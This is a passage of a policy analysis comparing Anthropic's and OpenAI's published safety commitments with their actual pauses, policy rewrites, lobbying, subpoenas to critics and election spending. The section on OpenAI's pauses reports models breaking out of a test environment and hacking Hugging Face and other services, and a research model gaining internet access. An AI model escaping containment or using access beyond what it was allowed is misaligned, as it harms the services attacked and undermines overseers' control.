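| Anthropic, July 2026 | Only for models that could automate AI research, and only if it has a clear lead or all such rivals have strong safeguards | Continue, if it publishes its reasons and the board and trust approve |
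| OpenAI, December 2023 | When a model's risk remains critical after safeguards | No provision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When a model reaches a critical threshold, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Lower its safeguards, if they remain stricter than the rival's and it meets three other conditions |

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework. It reasoned that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the company could handle political manipulation through its rules for users. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter AI Lab Watch judged the new version "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it took the risk of models misbehaving inside the company more seriously. But the newsletter concluded that the new version "isn't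 much of a commitment" because it hardly specified how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic did keep the part of its policy that came due first. On 22 May 2025 it released a new model, Claude Opus 4, under the ASL-3 safeguards. It hadn't established that the model could seriously help someone with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons, but it couldn't rule this out. The policy then in force required Anthropic to treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold, and so to apply the safeguards. The company could have saved money by assuming the model was below the threshold.

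The safeguards included automated filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic expected the security standard alone to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. It later reported that it had put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and that the need to comply had pushed it to build better filters. That explanation of its motives is Anthropic's own, but the filters exist and outsiders have tried to break them.

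Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep that spring. In 2023 it had committed to defining the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the security standard, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

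Those are the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic answered that few of them could do it, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, a danger that stolen weights would hardly affect. That argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, because nobody could then have suspected the company of changing the rule to fit the security it had ready.

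### Refusing the Pentagon

In February 2026, in the same week that it withdrew its general promise to pause, Anthropic refused the US Department of Defense's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, which could also deter firms that do business with the military from working with it. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

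No public pledge to a government required Anthropic to refuse. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves most other limits on use to a separate usage policy, which Anthropic can rewrite. The two exceptions were part of its terms with the department, and it could have agreed to change them. The refusal is better evidence of sincerity than a kept promise would be, because Anthropic could easily and legitimately have backed down, and it risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million.

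It also won the company considerable public sympathy, so how much it lost overall is hard to estimate. It is evidence mainly about surveillance and weapons. A company can hold firm against uses its staff find repugnant while being flexible about its promises to slow down, and Anthropic seems to have done both for at least one week in 2026.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. On 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's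 largest planned runs remained on hold after that, while smaller ones continued. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its monitoring and security "must stay ahead of those risks".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the pause as a promise kept, writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outpaced safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The written promise required a pause only if Astra had reached the critical level. In that case, OpenAI was supposed to halt Astra's development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so a partial two-week pause would satisfy the promise only if OpenAI had specified them by the time it resumed.

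"Cannot rule out" falls between the two, and OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's 2025 rule that a company in doubt must assume the worst. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still updating it in mid-August, after Astra had come close to that level.

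In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The 2025 framework did not specifically require OpenAI to stop after an incident like this. If OpenAI had evidence that its safeguards were failing, it had promised only to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. It therefore did more than it had promised, unless the models involved had reached the critical level. While the pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed a rule that would have justified it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers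 should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

Even eleven days is a significant delay in a close race. In August Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and that different approaches to safety could give them different release schedules. But the pauses may also have protected OpenAI from lawsuits, regulators and nervous investors after an embarrassing summer. A company worried only about its image would still have had reason to stop, so the pauses are weaker evidence of sincerity than they would have been without the break-ins.

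Anthropic, meanwhile, carried on, although it was the company best known for promising to pause. It announced in August that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It may have been right about its own models, and it hadn't just had the same accident as the company that stopped. But that company had mostly not promised to stop, so anyone comparing the two companies' published promises in 2023 would probably have guessed wrong about which would stop first.

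### Learning or retreat

Companies defend these revisions by arguing, with some justification, that a safety policy has to change as people learn more. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months. A year later, it disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late, that some had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one set was not designed to establish the promised safety margin. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. Keeping the original interval would probably have led to more frequent but less informative tests.

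A promise that a company can rewrite still binds it until it does so, and a public rewrite does some damage to its reputation. Anthropic's staff had to build the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 partly because a published policy required them. But those safeguards didn't demand a large sacrifice, and when the company foresaw requirements that might, it changed the policy. Such a promise works when the sacrifice is moderate but fails when it is large, which is when a promise to pause is most needed.

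The stated reason for a change is the best clue to whether a company has learned something about safety or backed down under pressure. It has learned something if it finds that a danger is smaller than it feared or that a test is uninformative. In 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards when a model showed signs that it could copy itself and operate alone. Such signs would instead lead to further tests and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first chose didn't call for ASL-3, and outsiders could examine and dispute that conclusion. The 2026 rewrite rested partly on a similar finding, that the tests were ambiguous. But uncertainty about a danger is normally a reason for more caution, and Anthropic's other reasons concerned rivals and politics. It had learned that keeping the promise might do it serious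 harm, or even backfire, but not that its models were safer than it had thought.

A change is also easier to trust when it is made long before a rule takes effect than when it is made eight days before. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite therefore looks somewhat better than the insider exemption, since the company made it before reaching the higher levels. OpenAI's rewrite looks worse because it came after Astra's test results, though the new text could turn out stricter.

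In place of its old promise to pause, Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. In April 2026 it also gave the trust the power to demand an outside review. The reports and reviews make the company more open. The goals are weaker commitments, and none of them obliges the company to stop anything. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, and five weeks later Anthropic announced that it had done so.

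A company could remain free to revise its promises as it learns and still make them harder to escape. Both the 2023 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy let the company publish a change and apply it almost immediately. Anthropic could instead promise that any loosening will take effect only after six months, and never for a model already in training. Changes that make a rule stricter could still apply at once. The delay would do little harm to a company correcting a real mistake, but it would prevent a company from dropping a rule for a model in training just as the rule became burdensome.

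## Company policy papers compared with company lobbying

A company can't rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own safety policy, so its response to proposed laws is a separate test of its promises. OpenAI is a good company to test this way because it has published detailed proposals for regulation and taken positions on several bills with similar content.

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page policy paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, by which it means AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them.

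### What OpenAI proposed and who would pay

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists all the proposals, eleven on sharing the gains from AI and nine on managing its risks. The table covers some of the most discussed proposals and the grants OpenAI offered.

| Proposal | Who would act | Who would pay | What OpenAI binds itself to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth | Congress, in consultation with AI companies | Undecided | Nothing |
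| Portable benefits, such as health insurance and pensions that follow workers from job to job | Governments, employers and benefit providers | "Multiple sources", which OpenAI doesn't name | Nothing |
| Higher taxes on large capital gains and AI-driven profits | Congress | Rich investors and profitable companies | Nothing |
| Audits of the few most capable models | Government standard-setters and outside auditors | Probably the audited companies | Nothing |
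| Reports of AI incidents and near-misses | AI companies and a designated authority | Mainly the companies, in staff time | Nothing |
| Research on these and related ideas | OpenAI | OpenAI | Fellowships and grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models |

The grants are a real but small promise. OpenAI didn't announce how many it would award, and credits for its own models cost it less than their face value. Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $13 billion, or about $100,000 every four minutes. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that by 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses to the paper and was reviewing potential recipients.

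The wealth fund would matter much more, but OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out its financing together, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels cites a more specific idea Sam Altman had raised elsewhere, under which large companies would give such a fund 2.5% of their market value in shares every year. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in April, according to Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, so the levy would have cost it about $21 billion in the first year. Endorsing that figure in the paper would have been much more informative than endorsing a fund that somebody else might pay for.

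OpenAI has promised to follow one of the paper's recommendations itself. In April it wrote that data centres should "pay their own way on energy", so that households don't subsidise them. It had already promised in January to do this at its Stargate data centres, and it repeated the commitment in its public policy agenda of 3 June (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders will struggle to check the promise unless they can see what a data centre uses and what it pays. OpenAI supports requiring this disclosure, but with exceptions for trade secrets and commercially sensitive information, which could cover most of what outsiders need.

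OpenAI could adopt several of its other proposals without waiting for a government. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI asks for structured ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave, which it "could implement tomorrow" for its own models. OpenAI also gives up nothing by recommending that AI companies become public benefit corporations, because it has already taken that legal form.

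### A useful agenda or an advertisement

Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, calls the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything policymakers have produced, but warns that AI companies' proposals will probably serve their own interests. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, finds "a solid foundation of redistributive ideas" in it and wants lawmakers to hold OpenAI to them. Searchlight had itself recommended a fund for modernising the electricity grid, so it has some reason to welcome support from a rich company. Vincent, who studies how people can use their data as leverage over AI companies, also likes many of the ideas and considers audits urgent.

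Salvaggio calls the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy in the form of policy proposals. He notes that the section on helping workers start AI-powered businesses states no role for the government, and that a "right to AI" could mean public subsidies for products like OpenAI's. The wealth fund would also give every citizen a financial interest in the AI industry's success.

Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected reactions from people who work on AI policy. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024 had already covered the same issues, and that a mechanism for carrying out the ideas was still missing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought changes this large would never happen without a huge political effort, and that proposing them without making that effort was "comms work to provide cover for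 regulatory nihilism". He suggested the industry redirect its political money and lobbying skill towards these changes.

Some critics of the paper doubt OpenAI's sincerity, but Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, takes the proposals at face value and objects that higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income would reduce investment in research and start-ups.

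Searchlight's approach seems the most practical, because legislators can quote the paper against OpenAI whether or not the company meant it. But the economic proposals are weak evidence of sincerity. Quartz expects most of the platform to make no progress under President Trump, and OpenAI risks as little by supporting a tax that won't pass as ExxonMobil did by supporting a carbon tax. The proposals on audits and incident reports are more informative, because legislators had already written them into bills that could pass.

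### OpenAI's record on similar bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also included a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Salvaggio compares these provisions with the 2026 paper and finds counterparts there for most of them.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, in a letter that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon said Congress should deal with the risks of AI instead. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision of the bill, and that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. Governor Gavin Newsom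 vetoed the bill in September.

Salvaggio suggests, sympathetically, that OpenAI objected more to a state making these rules, or to their details, than to their goals. Kwon's letter is consistent with an objection to state rules. But the federal alternative OpenAI supported at the time was much weaker. OpenAI endorsed a Senate bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, and the institute's standards were voluntary.

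California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't require outside audits. OpenAI did not endorse it before it passed. In a letter to Newsom that August, the company asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that proposal, a developer could have complied with state law by signing a voluntary federal agreement.

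| Bill | Overlap with OpenAI's 2026 proposals | OpenAI's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Audits, incident reports, safety plans | Opposed it | Veto in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Incident reports, published safety frameworks | Asked for other ways to comply; later listed it among laws it had supported | Law since September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Incident reports, published safety frameworks | Welcomed it once the governor had signed | Law since December 2025 |
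| SB 315, Illinois | Annual outside audits | Supported it before the governor signed | Law since July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Audits, incident reports, risk assessments | Supports its audits | Not passed by early December 2026 |

OpenAI's support has clearly grown and has come earlier. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). They included SB 813, on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. The legislature had already passed all four, but they still needed Newsom's signature. SB 1047 had failed at that stage, so an endorsement then can make a difference.

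Lehane admits that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and attributes the change to the recent jump in AI's abilities. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) warned states against "mission creep" and against conducting technical reviews that federal experts could do better. Only eight weeks later, Lehane supported a state system for independent assessors, though he still preferred a federal one.

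OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in August the company had been unable to rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model. Those events could have persuaded its managers that the danger was greater than they had thought, or that regulation was coming anyway and it was better to be seen supporting it.

Lehane's claim that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act gives the company too much credit. Before signing the RAISE Act, New York's governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Goldman notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the biggest donor to a super PAC that has campaigned against Alex Bores, the act's author. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode told Goldman that the April paper was "a real improvement" on OpenAI's earlier ones, but he hoped the company would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very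 policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction on who may stop a release. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal plan that would require the most capable models to undergo government testing before release. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would do the testing, could only recommend safeguards, not approve or block a release.

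Under that plan, a developer would have to publish the testers' findings and its response, so it could not quietly ignore a bad result, but it could still release the model. OpenAI has come to accept more disclosure and inspection while keeping control over releases, the decision that affects its income most. In September Lehane also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose letting a regulator enforce them against a particular release.

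### The subpoenas to advocacy groups

OpenAI's dealings with its critics are part of its record too. In 2025 it was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop it from restructuring into a more conventional company. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it.

Encode was one of them. That October, Calvin, its general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served the subpoena at his home, and that OpenAI had demanded private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode had helped to promote. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics while the bill was under debate. Goldman reports that OpenAI had implied Musk was secretly funding Encode, which Encode denies.

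Kwon replied publicly that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that groups that enter a lawsuit should expect questions about their funding. He called the subpoena routine, said that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and denied that the subpoena had anything to do with opposing regulation. "We did not oppose SB 53", he wrote, adding that OpenAI had only commented on how to harmonise the bill with other standards.

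Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Encode's funding but less convincing for the demand about SB 53, since OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for messages about a bill. It also doesn't fit the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that received a similar subpoena even though its founder says it had taken no part in the lawsuit. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena is expensive for a group with few staff.

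Some people inside OpenAI were uneasy too. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote at some risk to his career that "this doesn't seem great". He is still at OpenAI, now as chief futurist, and was one of the three people it chose to present the April paper at a public event.

### One federal rule, or no rule in particular

OpenAI's defenders can argue that it has consistently wanted one national rule, because fifty different state laws would be expensive to follow and would leave national security to officials without access to secret intelligence. Opposing SB 1047 in 2024 and supporting a federal law in 2026 would then follow from the same principle.

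OpenAI calls the idea "reverse federalism", in which states pass very similar laws, Congress turns them into a national law, and that law then replaces state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly summarises the June plan as a proposal to codify the state laws and then preempt the states. In the plan, OpenAI describes the state requirements as a foundation for the federal law, "not its endpoint". A federal law that followed this description would be at least as strict as the laws it replaced.

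Critics reply that OpenAI supports rules in general and resists each one in particular. Two episodes help to decide between these views.

The first is a filing from March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plans. OpenAI warned of "layers of laws and bureaucracy" that could keep people from enjoying the benefits of AI. It asked the federal government to relieve developers of the burden of state bills through preemption, and offered voluntary cooperation with federal agencies in exchange. If OpenAI had mainly wanted a single rule, it would have asked Congress to write one instead of offering a promise.

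The second is its record in Europe. The EU's AI Act is a single law for 27 countries, so nobody could object to it as a patchwork, but Salvaggio reports that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of it that would have increased oversight. In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (2026), Nemitz, a former European Commission official, recalls that Altman threatened to leave Europe if OpenAI could not comply. Altman withdrew the threat within days. Nemitz also cites an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, which found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped weaken the code of practice that accompanies the law. OpenAI later signed the code and says it was the first US company to do so.

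The claim of consistency therefore explains OpenAI's opposition to state laws but not the rest of its record up to 2025. Since June 2026 the company has asked for mandatory federal rules, which is a real change. In September, Gold and Wu (2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive company in bipartisan Senate talks on an AI bill (*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

If a strong-sounding federal bill preempts state laws but sets weak national rules, companies end up with fewer obligations than before, even though they supported regulation throughout. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Lehane called the representatives' work "a productive step forward".

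The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its requirements grow with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI soon endorsed the audits, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement did not guarantee progress, and in mid-September Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

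Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version, like two rival proposals, would not override stronger state laws. Whether a company still supports the bill should therefore help show whether it wants audits or mainly wants to be rid of state laws.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft

Anthropic has the best record of the five companies on particular bills, though not a perfect one. In July 2024 it told Wiener that it would support SB 1047 if he made several changes, including dropping a new state agency and punishing companies mainly after harm had occurred. Wiener adopted many of the changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this, and he stopped short of endorsing it. This was better than simply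 opposing the bill, but legislators have little reason to make concessions if they get only lukewarm support in return.

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. It also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws while Congress was seriously considering one, and argued for a federal transparency law instead. Both positions set Anthropic against much of its industry and the White House. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that an early version of the RAISE Act was too broad, and the company welcomed that law only after the governor had signed it.

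Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047. In March 2025, Google asked the Trump administration for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged senators that June to approve a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. All four companies had signed the White House and Seoul commitments. The ban would have stopped states from making those promises binding for a decade, and Congress had nothing ready to replace state laws.

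Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The code asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. In Seoul, Meta had already promised to publish a framework and assess such risks. It may have had good objections to other parts of the code, such as the copyright rules, but a company could sign the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

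Microsoft's record on model safety is hard to judge because it has often left lobbying to trade associations. In 2023 its president, Brad Smith, proposed that governments license the most capable models, a far stricter rule than SB 1047. The clearest recent conflict concerns data centres. Nemitz cites an April 2026 investigation by Investigate Europe, the Guardian and others, which found that Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope had obtained a clause in EU law that keeps environmental data on individual data centres secret. The final text differed from the industry's proposal by only a couple of words. In the Netherlands, Microsoft and Google then submitted blank forms or no data on their centres' energy use. Promises by either company about its data centres' energy use in Europe are now much harder to check.

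### What lobbying totals leave out

According to its federal filings, OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic reported $720,000 and Meta about $24 million for 2024. Nemitz reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent millions more in the first nine months of 2025.

These totals are a poor measure of how hard a company fights AI regulation. Meta's figure covers everything it lobbies about, including privacy, child safety and competition law, while nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending concerns AI. The filings list the bills a company lobbied on, but the company doesn't have to state which side it took, so its total could include money spent supporting a federal equivalent of SB 53.

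The federal totals also exclude:

- lobbying in state capitals, where most of the fights over AI safety bills have taken place, and in Brussels;
- what a trade association spends on its members' behalf, which appears only in the association's own filing;
- advice from consultants who plan a campaign but rarely meet officials themselves;
- policy papers, grants, advertising, lawsuits and super PACs.

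OpenAI's letter to Newsom, its April paper and its subpoenas would not count toward its federal lobbying total. Letters and testimony are better evidence than spending because they record what a company asked for. But companies choose which ones to publish and may ask for something else in private meetings.

### How companies influence the rules

Researchers have begun to study influence more systematically. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry might shape American rules to suit itself. They then counted how many interviews brought up each channel of influence:

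| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control over information that officials need | 9 |
| The prestige of companies and their leaders | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

OpenAI's April paper is an example of agenda-setting, the channel mentioned most often in the interviews. Lucia Velasco, an economist who formerly led AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that the paper "deserves to be taken seriously as an agenda-setting exercise", but that the conversation should not end with the company that started it. The interviews show what informed people worry about, but they can't establish how strong each channel is, since an expert may mention lobbying simply because everyone knows about it.

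Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical safety work can weaken oversight in a subtler way. If a company develops the leading tests for dangerous models, officials may adopt those tests as the standard, and oversight then moves towards voluntary measures that the industry controls. Their argument rests on legal and technical analysis, not on measurements of what regulators did. A company could design its tests honestly and still end up deciding what regulators look for.

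*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) directly examined one channel of influence, the comments people send to US federal agencies that ask for input on AI rules. If companies win by overwhelming officials with technical information, their comments should contain more evidence than anyone else's.

The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They removed attachments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract every citation and checked its output against about a hundred hand-labelled comments. They then compared groups, adjusting for comment length.

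Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than every other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, campaign groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. When businesses cited research, they were no more likely than other groups to rely on papers not yet peer-reviewed.

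Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators with information. But they point out that this result is in tension with companies' own calls for "evidence-based policymaking". The study counts citations, but a regulator may learn more from one internal test result than from twenty articles. It also left out reports attached to comments, which might contain a company's best evidence. Its "business" category includes every kind of firm that commented, so the result may not hold for the few that build frontier models.

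Trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations. If so, a company's own comment can look mild while its association makes the legal case on its behalf.

Calls for more evidence can also delay a rule. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite the debate over SB 1047, in which members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty risks and Newsom wrote in his veto that rules must rest on empirical evidence. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used similar arguments for decades. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence matters, and warn against assuming that everyone who asks for it is stalling. They object that governments would get the evidence from audits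 and incident reports. Rejecting those measures for lack of evidence keeps the evidence scarce, which most benefits the companies that hold the data.

### Do companies that ask for regulation want to capture it?

Other critics are more suspicious of companies when they ask for regulation than when they resist it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* applies a milder form of the argument, that rules can raise smaller rivals' costs, to OpenAI's April paper.

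OpenAI anticipated the charge in April, when it wrote that governments should regulate AI "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture" but to protect children and national security and to encourage innovation. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that SB 53's main requirements exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Lehane likewise wants federal rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier.

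These exemptions are a good answer to the claim that the rules would crush start-ups. Nemitz suspects that OpenAI wants a "regulatory moat", but he also complains that its plan would leave smaller developers below the threshold of serious scrutiny, and a rule can't keep out companies it doesn't apply to. The moat argument applies better to a challenger that has just reached the frontier and must pay for audits from a much smaller income than OpenAI's.

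Capture can also mean weak rules, which was the main concern of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. A company that wants to keep rivals out would ask for expensive rules that apply to as many developers as possible, while one that wants to be left alone would ask for rules that sound strict but rarely force it to do anything. The industry's campaign for a ten-year ban on state laws fits the second aim far better.

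Under one clause in OpenAI's federal plan, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish testing it within a legal time limit, for example because it lacked staff or computers. The clause protects developers from a slow or incompetent agency, which is a legitimate worry. But it would also let a company escape the tests if Congress kept CAISI short of money. In the same plan, OpenAI asks for CAISI to have permanent legal status, competitive salaries and sufficient funding. Budget negotiations get far less attention than a policy paper, so whether OpenAI's lobbyists press for that money there will be good evidence of what the company wants from the tests.

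## Election spending by AI interests in 2026

Unlike lobbying, election spending can help decide who holds office. It can also frighten or reward politicians long before they vote on a bill. In the 2026 midterms, AI executives, investors and companies paid for tens of millions of dollars of advertising in congressional races. Some of the ads attacked the politician who wrote a state law that makes several of the companies' own promises legally binding.

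### How a company can give nothing while its president gives millions

The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United opened the way for companies and rich individuals to spend without limit on US elections, usually through super PACs. A super PAC can't give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one, but it can buy any amount of advertising. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A non-profit "social welfare" group doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that such a group may donate to a super PAC as long as most of its work isn't election work. The super PAC then reports only the non-profit's name.

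FEC filings attribute an executive's political donations to the executive rather than the company. OpenAI relied on this distinction in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, on 1 June 2026. It wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and had no employee-funded political committee. But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI. According to Gizmodo, they gave the same amount to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. OpenAI called the couple's involvement with Leading the Future personal, and wrote that it neither directs the super PAC nor has "visibility into their operations".

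The claim about donations is probably true, since the super PAC would have to disclose a gift from OpenAI in its filings. The claim about distance is more doubtful. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the network. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say".

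Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network, and OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. Outsiders can't verify this, because Build American AI is a non-profit that does not disclose its donors.

Even if OpenAI's statement is entirely accurate, Brockman's gifts are evidence about the company because he helps run it, though they are weaker evidence than a company donation would be. Many of his colleagues disliked the super PAC, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival, the Guardrails Alliance, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

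The Brockmans also never gave the second half of the $50 million that Leading the Future had announced they would donate. The super PAC had said that half would come in 2025 and half in 2026, and in February it said the second half would arrive by the end of March. In June Brockman told OpenAI staff that the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public did not learn this until the New York Times reported it on 30 September, so for months a politician worried about Leading the Future could have believed that another $25 million was coming.

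### The two networks, and Meta

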